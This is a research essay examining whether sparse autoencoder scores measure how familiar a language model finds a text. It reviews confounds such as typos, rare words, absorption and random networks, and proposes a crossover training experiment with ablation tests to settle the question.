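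Suppose a latent is active on 0.1% of tokens in the base model and 10% in the chat model. Its weight in the energy score should fall from 6.9 to 2.2. A detector that still used the base model's frequency would treat routine chat-model behaviour, such as refusing a request, as rare.

SAEs do transfer well when measured by their effect on the model's predictions. He et al. replaced activations in the chat version of Llama with reconstructions from their base-model SAEs, and found no significant degradation except in the last layer. For one middle-layer SAE, the replacement raised the model's loss by 0.090 on chat histories, compared with 0.162 for the base model on web text. They caution that predictions on chat text may be more robust to errors. A large reconstruction error can also have a small effect on predictions, and the energy score includes the error but not its effect.

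### Latents that come from the data

Goldowsky-Dill objected that an SAE can't learn a latent for something its training text lacks. Adding unfamiliar text to the SAE's training data would address this but create the opposite problem.

In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, the interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim imagines a language model trained on the Pile with Wikipedia removed, and an SAE trained on that model's activations using text that does include Wikipedia. He expects the SAE to learn latents for Wikipedia's citation format and objective style. He would not call these features of the model, because the model was not trained on Wikipedia and so there was no reason for it to reserve directions for them.

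The SAE's loss function makes this outcome likely. Suppose Wikipedia supplies a share f of the SAE's training tokens and shifts their activations by a vector v that no existing latent can reconstruct. Each of those tokens then adds ‖v‖² to the loss. A new latent with strength z, pointing along v, would change this to

(‖v‖ − z)² + λz

which is smallest at z = ‖v‖ − λ/2. Averaged over all tokens, the new latent lowers the loss by

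f(‖v‖ − λ/2)²

This is positive whenever the shift is longer than λ/2. The formula doesn't depend on whether later layers of the model use v. An SAE with a limited number of latents will tend to learn the ones for large, frequent shifts, regardless of what the model does with those shifts.

The same reasoning applies to typos. An SAE trained on a mixture of clean and misspelled stories would probably learn a typo latent, even if the model had never seen a typo. That latent would help a detector, but it would be very weak evidence that the model represents typos as unfamiliar. A latent from an SAE trained only on clean stories would be better evidence. However, Heimersheim points out that a concept can be common in the model's training text without the model using it, so matching the SAE's training set to the model's doesn't fully solve the problem.

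In another of Heimersheim's examples, an SAE trained on a model's activations while it plays strategy games learns a latent for strategic deception, but the model actually uses a broader feature for power dynamics. The deceptive moves in those games happen to lie in one direction. A monitor built on the deception latent would miss deception that arises from the broader feature in other settings. A latent for unfamiliar text might fail in the same way if researchers found it using only typos.

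Some of the Wikipedia latents could still reflect real features. The rest of the Pile contains textbooks and scientific papers, so the model may well have a feature for neutral, factual prose, which Wikipedia would also activate. To check this, Heimersheim wants a test that relies on the model and not on the dataset, such as trying to pick out five SAE latents from a mix that includes five invented directions with similar properties. Theoretical work on superposition suggests a way to do this. A model that computes with superposed features may need to suppress small disturbances in arbitrary directions, so it might respond differently to changes along its own features.

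### Interpretable latents in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) removed the effect of training by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then trained SAEs on both the original and the random models. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers measured how well each description predicted where its latent was active.

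In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control condition where every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, scores were close to chance.

One possible reason is that text is sparse before any model processes it, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are non-zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

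Wx = (WD)z

The random network changes the directions but leaves the sparse list z intact, so an SAE could recover z even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

The random models' latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas the trained models' latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represented more abstract properties. The scores of trained and random models also overlapped less when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

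Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They reply that language may be a special case because its meaningful concepts tend to be rare in the data, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. They conclude only that a high average interpretability score doesn't prove that SAEs have found something a trained model learned.

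A more troubling possibility for OOD detection is that the scores would work even on a random network, which can't be familiar with anything. An SAE trained on such a network's activations for clean stories might still reconstruct misspelled ones badly, because typos create letter sequences that the SAE has not seen. Part of the energy score's rise would then have no connection to what the model learned. Suresh and colleagues don't report scores for a random network. Their fine-tuning results are some evidence that the scores reflect what the model had learned, since it learned more from high-scoring stories, but those stories may just have contained more severe typos.

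Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's columns at random directions and trained the rest. They used the best single latent to classify text by properties such as sentiment, language and news topic. With about 225 latents active per token, the accuracy was 0.70, the same as for a fully trained SAE of the same design.

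Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results partly to chance, since some of an SAE's tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept. A search for a latent that separates familiar from unfamiliar text might therefore find a fairly good one even if its direction was random. The random directions did make reconstruction much worse. In another SAE design with 160 active latents, the version with random directions explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained version. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves.

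### Length, position and rare words

One simple alternative is that the scores could reflect the length of the text. A longer text usually activates more distinct latents, and typos can lengthen a text by splitting its words into more tokens. A few extreme tokens can make the mean energy score depend on length too. The first token in a transformer often has an unusually large activation, and He and colleagues excluded the marker that opens each document from their SAEs' training data. If the first token scores 10,000 and all the others score 500, the mean is 975 for a text of 20 tokens and 548 for a text of 200, even though the other tokens score the same in both texts.

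A token's position may also matter. In *Llama Scope*, both the error and the count were higher at positions far beyond the 1,024-token contexts used to train the SAEs. A detector calibrated on short messages could therefore flag a long contract just because it is long.

Rescaling doesn't fully remove the effect of activation size. To train every SAE with the same settings, He et al. multiply all the activations from a given part of the model by one constant that gives them a standard average length. A token whose activation was twice the average length before rescaling still is afterwards. If typos lengthened the activations, the energy score could rise for that reason alone.

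Rare words affect the score more directly, because many latents respond to a single token and the energy score gives a rare token's latent a large weight. A latent for a token that occurs once in 100,000 has a weight of 11.5, compared with 4.6 for one that occurs once in 100. A chemistry textbook could therefore score highly because of its vocabulary, even if the model was trained on hundreds of chemistry textbooks. This isn't entirely an error, since rare words do make a text less probable, but a table of word frequencies would contain the same information. An SAE trained on a random network could probably produce this effect too, because its latents are even more closely tied to single tokens.

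The agreement between layers in the TinyStories model also suggests that the scores reflect surface features of the text. With typos in 80% of words, layer 0 and layer 6 agreed closely on which stories were corrupted (Cohen's kappa of 0.933). Layer 0 is the output of the first of the model's eight blocks. The model has done little processing by then, so the signal probably reflects odd letter sequences rather than how unusual the story is as a whole. This evidence is only suggestive, because layers are bound to agree on such an easy task.

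### Recognising the source of a text

A detector can also separate two collections of text by recognising who wrote them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing mainly by its punctuation, which reveals little about how familiar the text is to the model. GPT-2's training data predates ChatGPT, so a GPT-2 latent that identified ChatGPT's answers would be identifying a source the model had never seen. But those answers might still be easier for GPT-2 to predict than most of the human writing in its training data, because they use common words and regular grammar.

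In the TinyStories model, by contrast, AI-written text is in distribution and the human-written poems and plays are OOD, because GPT-4 wrote all of the training stories. Shakespeare and the more modern poems both had higher energy scores than the stories, but a score that only measured the absence of GPT-4's style could have given the same result. Human-written children's stories in simple modern English would be a better comparison. The typo experiments avoid this problem because they compare two versions of the same stories.

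### Latents that are inactive when they should be active

A latent can also miss cases of the property it seems to represent. One cause is *absorption*, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose a model represents "this word is misspelled" along a direction u and "this word is *the*" along a perpendicular direction v, both of length one. The common typo "teh" then has activation u + v. An SAE can describe it with two latents of strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. It can also learn one latent for "teh", with direction (u + v)/√2 and strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both descriptions are exact, so the loss favours the second if "teh" is common enough. The general misspelling latent will then be inactive on "teh", although the model represents the word as misspelled.

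A familiarity latent could have similar gaps. If it were inactive on some kind of strange text, we couldn't conclude that the model failed to represent the strangeness, because a more specific latent might have absorbed it. Absorption could also help explain why the active-latent count rises. The SAE can represent "teh" with one latent but might need two for a rare typo such as "dargon". This difference depends on how often each typo occurs in the SAE's training text, so it could appear even if both typos were equally familiar to the model.

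Latents can also have low sensitivity, meaning they are inactive on many inputs that resemble the ones that activate them. The "living room" latent that was inactive on the French phrase is an extreme example. The usual interpretability tests may not reveal low sensitivity. Korznikov and colleagues tested each latent's description on 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 random passages that didn't. A latent for measurements that was inactive on half of all measurements could still score well on this test, because few random passages contain a measurement.

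### Missing features and structured error

SAEs can fail to learn a feature at all. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some directions were active in about one example in 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active.

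This makes it harder to find a latent for unfamiliarity. The L1 penalty favours such a latent over one for familiarity, because the unfamiliarity latent would usually be zero. But a latent lowers the loss in proportion to how often it is active, and an unfamiliarity feature would rarely be active on ordinary training text. An SAE might therefore miss the feature even if the model has it. The artificial directions were all independent of one another, unlike real features, so the exact percentages may not carry over to language models.

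The same result suggests that if an SAE learns mainly frequent features, the rarer ones end up in its reconstruction error, including many that the model has learned and uses. The error would then have structure, which fits the earlier finding that replacing an activation with its reconstruction disturbs a model's predictions more than a random change of the same size. A text about a specialised subject could have a large error because it activates many rare features, even if the model's training covered the subject well.

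### Different latents from different starting weights

Korznikov and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why SAEs with different random starting weights learn different latents. They found that an SAE's loss levels off early in training, while its decoder columns are still close to their random starting directions. When they forced the columns to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those directions, one type of SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 without the restriction. If SAEs need only small adjustments to random directions, different starting points would plausibly lead to different latents.

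This is a serious problem for a detector that relies on one latent, because that latent may have no counterpart in another SAE. Suresh and colleagues reply that their scores use totals over all the latents. They argue that individual latents vary but the space they jointly span is consistent. Taken literally, this argument is weak. The small model's activations have 512 dimensions and its SAEs have at least 2,048 latents, so almost any set of decoder columns, even random ones, would span the whole space.

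Their experimental evidence is stronger, since SAEs trained from three other sets of starting weights gave nearly identical energy scores. This rules out one lucky set of latents as the cause of the result, but not the other explanations. All of the SAEs learned from the same clean stories, so the score would be just as stable if it mainly reflected what is unfamiliar to the SAE.

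## What experiment would settle the question?

In most existing experiments, text that is new to the model also differs in spelling or content, or is new to the SAE. A better experiment would use the same text throughout and change what the model was trained on.

Published studies provide both models whose training data is known and a good control for causal tests. The crossover design and the test of generality below are proposals, and nobody seems to have carried them out on SAE scores.

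### Models with known training data

The simplest starting point is an open model whose training corpus anyone can search. Ai2, the research institute behind the OLMo models, released Olmo 3 with its full training data, including a pretraining corpus of about 9.3 trillion tokens (Willison, 2025). *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces a model's output back to its training text. Ai2 says the tool can work with any model whose training data is available.

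OLMoTrace looks for the longest word-for-word matches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the method it builds on, called an infini-gram, which predicts the next token w directly from the corpus:

P(w | context) = count(s followed by w) / count(s)

The average length of the longest run of tokens ending at each position in a text that also occurs in the training corpus could measure the text's familiarity. This measure doesn't depend on the model or the SAE. If SAE scores fell as the average rose, among texts of similar length and vocabulary, the scores would at least be related to what the model had seen.

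This test would be easy to run but weak. A paraphrase of a famous story might have only short matches, although the model has learned both the plot and the style. The texts would also differ in content, and to remove that difference, researchers need models trained on different data.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran the final 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with some documents inserted. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. They compared this run with Ai2's original, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. In their main analysis, which used documents new to the model, a single exposure raised the log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token. The inserted document gained more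 than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

Their result for documents they did not insert is more relevant to OOD detection. The arXiv papers left out of training also became more probable, by 0.0421 per token, presumably because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Inserting a paper added only another 0.0232. Familiarity with a kind of text can therefore matter more than exposure to a particular document. An experiment on OOD detection should measure this familiarity, using new documents from the same source as the training documents.

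*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained public models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and inserted each test text into the training data a random number of times, from 0 to 256. For passages from little-known books, the largest model's prediction error separated inserted passages from omitted ones with an AUROC of 0.539 after one copy, 0.732 after 16 and 0.996 after 64. A score that tracks familiarity should fall as the number of copies rises over the same range. Researchers could check this without training a new language model, but they would mostly be measuring memory of particular passages.

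These two studies measured the models' predictions. The closest study of activations is *Fresh in memory* (2025), which fine-tuned a model in six stages. The average activations for test prompts from the six stages lay along a straight line in training order, and the direction of this line carried over to other fine-tuning runs. Activations can therefore contain information about a model's training history. But this result is about how recently the model saw something, and doesn't show that the model has a feature for text it never saw.

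### The crossover design

The proposed crossover uses two models of the same size. Both train on a shared core corpus, such as children's stories. The first also sees corpus A, such as recipes, and the second also sees corpus B, such as legal contracts. The experiment then has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on each model's activations, using only text from the core.
2. Run both models on new recipes and new contracts that neither model saw in training.
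3. Express each score as the number of standard deviations above that model's average for new core text.

The recipes are then in distribution for the first model and out of distribution for the second, while the contracts are the reverse. Both kinds of text are equally new to the two SAEs. Both models also read the same texts, so words, tokens and length can't explain a difference between the models. Even a random network could give recipes a high score, but two random networks should show no consistent difference that depends on which corpus each was assigned.

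Suppose the average scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Recipes (A) | Contracts (B) |
|---|---|---|
| First model: core and recipes | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Second model: core and contracts | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The *membership effect* is how much a text's score rises when its corpus is missing from the model's training data, averaged over the two corpora:

½[(1.0 − 0.2) + (1.1 − 0.3)] = 0.8

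The *content effect* is how much higher contracts score than recipes, averaged over the two models:

½[(1.1 + 0.3) − (0.2 + 1.0)] = 0.1

In this example, the score depends mainly on what the model has seen. If the membership effect were 0.1 and the content effect 0.8, the score would mainly reflect the difference between recipes and contracts.

Using both corpora also keeps a general difference between the models from biasing the estimate. Suppose the second model's SAE scored both recipes and contracts 0.5 higher. The estimated membership effect would then be 1.3 from recipes alone and 0.3 from contracts alone, but the average would still be 0.8.

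### What could go wrong

The membership effect could be negative. A model trained on recipes may develop specific features for them, such as one for cooking times, and an SAE trained only on the core might have no latents for those features. The SAE could then reconstruct recipes worse in the model trained on them. Researchers should report the reconstruction error and the active-latent count separately, because opposite changes in the two could cancel out in the energy score.

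Researchers should also repeat the experiment with SAEs trained on the core corpus and both extra corpora. Both SAEs will then have been trained on recipes and contracts, while the models stay the same. If the membership effect is positive in one version of the experiment and negative in the other, the score depends too much on the SAE's training data to be a reliable measure of familiarity.

When a model sees each corpus during training also matters. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most about 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. If the first model saw all its recipes in the last week of training, a high score for contracts might reflect the recency signal in *Fresh in memory*. Spreading the extra corpora evenly through training would avoid this problem.

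Researchers should use perplexity to check that training made each corpus familiar to its model. The first model should predict new recipes better than the second does, and the second should predict new contracts better. If this doesn't happen, the SAE scores can't answer the question. Researchers should also calculate the membership effect for perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, to see whether the SAE adds anything to these simpler measures.

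Five pairs of small models with different starting weights would be more convincing than one pair of large ones. With only one pair, testing on ten thousand recipes would measure the difference between the two models precisely, but that difference might come from their random starting weights. Models the size of the 25-million-parameter one used for TinyStories would take little compute to train.

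### A crossover with existing models

Researchers could try an approximate crossover on models that already exist. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 corpora. One corpus is Dolma 1.7 without its code collection, and another is Dolma 1.7 without its Reddit collection, so each includes the collection the other lacks and they share the rest of Dolma. The models and corpora are public, so researchers would only need to train the SAEs.

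The models trained on at most 100 billion tokens from Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion, so most of its code and Reddit posts should be new even to the models that saw those collections. The largest models have three complete training runs with different random seeds. The main weakness is that ordinary web pages contain snippets of code and forum conversations, so neither kind of text would be entirely new to either model, which would make the membership effect smaller.

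Wei and colleagues' suite is another approximation. Three of its 1-billion-parameter models each had only one category of inserted text, such as copyrighted-style passages or personal biographies. However, all the inserted text together made up less than 0.1% of the main models' training data, probably too little to make a whole kind of text familiar.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) released larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, trained with and without data filtering. Researchers could use them to test whether a result holds at a larger scale. But they allow a comparison in only one direction, because the unfiltered model was trained on the text that the filters removed, and no model was trained on a different collection of text in its place.

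### Comparing latents between two SAEs

The crossover allows direct comparison of active-latent counts and reconstruction errors, but these measures can't support the representation claim. Individual latents are harder to compare because latent 12 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 12 in the other.

Researchers could match latents by when they are active, running the same core text through both models and pairing latents whose activation strengths correlate at, say, 0.8 or higher across tokens. Leaving out recipes and contracts would keep the matching from influencing the result. However, a latent for unfamiliarity might be active too rarely on core text to match reliably.

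Researchers could instead start with one model trained on the core and one SAE for that model. They would make two copies of the model and continue training one on the core and recipes and the other on the core and contracts. They would then fine-tune the original SAE separately for each copy, using only core text. Latent 12 would probably keep a similar role in both SAEs, which researchers could check on core text. But the recipes and contracts would be added late in training, so this version would be less able to separate familiarity from recency.

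It may be best to apply the same selection rule to each SAE and compare what the two chosen latents respond to, without matching individual latents across models. The representation claim requires each model to have a latent that tracks its own training distribution, but these latents don't need to point in the same direction. A latent for unfamiliarity should be active on contracts in the first model and on recipes in the second, whereas a latent for legal language might be active on contracts in both.

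### Does one latent work on other kinds of unfamiliar text?

The selection rule should use only ordinary text from the core. Researchers could count how often each subject appears in the core, then look for a latent that separates passages about rare subjects from passages about common ones. The two groups of passages should be similar in length and, as far as possible, in word frequency. The model's uncertainty about the next token should also be about the same in both groups, so that the latent isn't just tracking uncertainty.

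Researchers would then fix the latent, its layer and the threshold before looking at any other kind of text. The tests could include:

- recipes and contracts in the crossover models
- typos, with correctly spelled words split into the same number of tokens as a control
- sentences with their words in random order
- a new format, such as an error log
- a familiar but unpredictable phrase, such as "My favourite colour is", on which the latent should be inactive

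Fixing the latent in advance matters because the best of many useless latents can score fairly well by chance. With 200 familiar and 200 unfamiliar texts, the AUROC of a useless latent has a standard error of about 0.029. The best of 65,536 independent useless latents would be about 4.3 standard errors above 0.5, an AUROC of roughly 0.62, but its expected AUROC on new texts would be 0.5.

The latent's worst result is more informative than its average. AUROCs of 0.95 on new subjects and 0.50 on typos average to 0.73, but they suggest that the latent detects unfamiliar subjects rather than unfamiliarity in general. Such a latent could still be useful, and the narrower description would more accurately reflect what the model represents.

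A project list from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, includes two related problems: how well SAEs generalise to different data distributions, and how to show that their features reflect the model and not only the dataset. The crossover addresses the second problem for familiarity. If two models are given the same contracts and only the model that wasn't trained on contracts activates its latent, the text alone can't explain the difference.

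### Does the model use the latent?

To test the use claim, researchers would change the latent and observe the model's later predictions. If the latent has strength z and its decoder column is d, setting its strength to c changes the activation to

x′ = x + (c − z)d

Setting c to 0 removes the latent's contribution. When raising c, researchers should use a value that occurs on natural text, because the effects of very large edits to the entity latents mostly disappeared at natural values.

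Liu and Deng (2026) use a good control for this test in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. They took latents that seemed to promote a coherent group of words, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". They set each latent to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing a control latent from the same layer that was active at the same token and made a contribution of similar size. Removing the chosen latent had a larger effect on the score of its main word than removing the control in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the chosen latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls.

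A latent for unfamiliarity may not promote any particular word, so the test should measure the entropy of the next-token distribution. Liu and Deng point out that a latent can also change which tokens the next layer attends to. A latent could therefore matter a lot even if its decoder direction doesn't resemble any word.

Other latents make a better control than random directions. If models respond differently to changes along their own features, as Heimersheim suggests, almost any real feature could have more effect than a random direction, even if it were unrelated to familiarity.

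If the model uses the latent to reduce its confidence, removing the latent on unfamiliar text should make the model overconfident. Entropy alone can't show this, because a model can also become more confident by making better predictions. When a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, its average loss equals its average entropy, so average loss minus average entropy is a simple measure of overconfidence.

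Suppose the first model has an average entropy of 2.9 and a loss of 3.0 on contracts. After researchers remove the latent, the entropy falls to 2.5 and the loss rises to 3.3. The model has become more confident and less accurate, and the gap between loss and entropy has grown from 0.1 to 0.8. If both had risen to about 3.4, the latent would more likely have contained useful information about the contract itself. Raising the latent's activation on recipes, which this model knows, should increase the entropy.

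Testing for hedging and refusals requires chat models. Researchers could give both crossover models the same instruction tuning, then ask them questions about recipes and contracts. Differences in training data can survive this step, since Banaei and colleagues found that 89% of the average effect of their insertions remained after the official post-training. If the latent affects these behaviours, removing it should make the first model hedge or refuse less often on contracts, and raising it should make that model do so more often on recipes. Graders should not know which latent the researchers changed.

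### What each result would mean

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. A 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.1 for the membership effect would rule out an effect as large as 0.8, but an interval from −0.5 to 0.9 would not. Failing to separate the training recipes from new ones would also be little evidence against familiarity with recipes in general. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that a standard loss-based test can't detect whether a model saw an average document once the training set is large enough relative to the model.

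If the SAE scores show no membership effect, a linear probe might still detect one, but testing this would require more than two corpora. With ten, each model could train on the core and five corpora chosen at random. Researchers could train a probe on eight of the ten to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, then test it on the other two, one familiar and one unfamiliar. Because the assignment is random, subject matter alone would give the probe no consistent advantage over many repetitions.

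The representation claim is the hardest to refute, because an SAE can miss a feature that the model has. Except where noted, the table covers cases where perplexity shows a clear membership effect.

| Result | Claim it bears on | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity shows no membership effect | None | The training did not make the extra corpora familiar enough | All three claims |
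| SAE totals show a positive membership effect in repeated runs | Separability | Strong support, since the text is the same in both models | Whether any feature represents familiarity |
| SAE totals show only a content effect | Separability | These scores do not track familiarity at the layers tested | Whether another method could |
| SAE totals and a probe tested on new corpora both show precise null results | Separability | Strong evidence against it at those layers, for linear methods and these scores | Other layers and nonlinear methods |
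| A latent fixed in advance follows membership and works on several other shifts | Representation | Strong support for a general familiarity feature | Whether the model uses it |
| The latent follows membership but fails on typos or shuffled words | Representation | Support for a narrower feature | Whether other features cover the remaining cases |
| No latent passes the tests | Representation | This SAE has no usable familiarity latent | Whether the model represents familiarity in another form |
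| Removing the latent makes the model overconfident on unfamiliar text, much more than removing control latents does | Use | Strong support, if the latent also passed the earlier tests | Which later parts of the model use it |
| Only changes far outside the natural range have an effect | Use | The direction can influence behaviour | Whether it does so on ordinary inputs |
| Removing the latent has no more effect than removing control latents | Use | Evidence against reliance on this latent alone | Whether other latents contain the same information |
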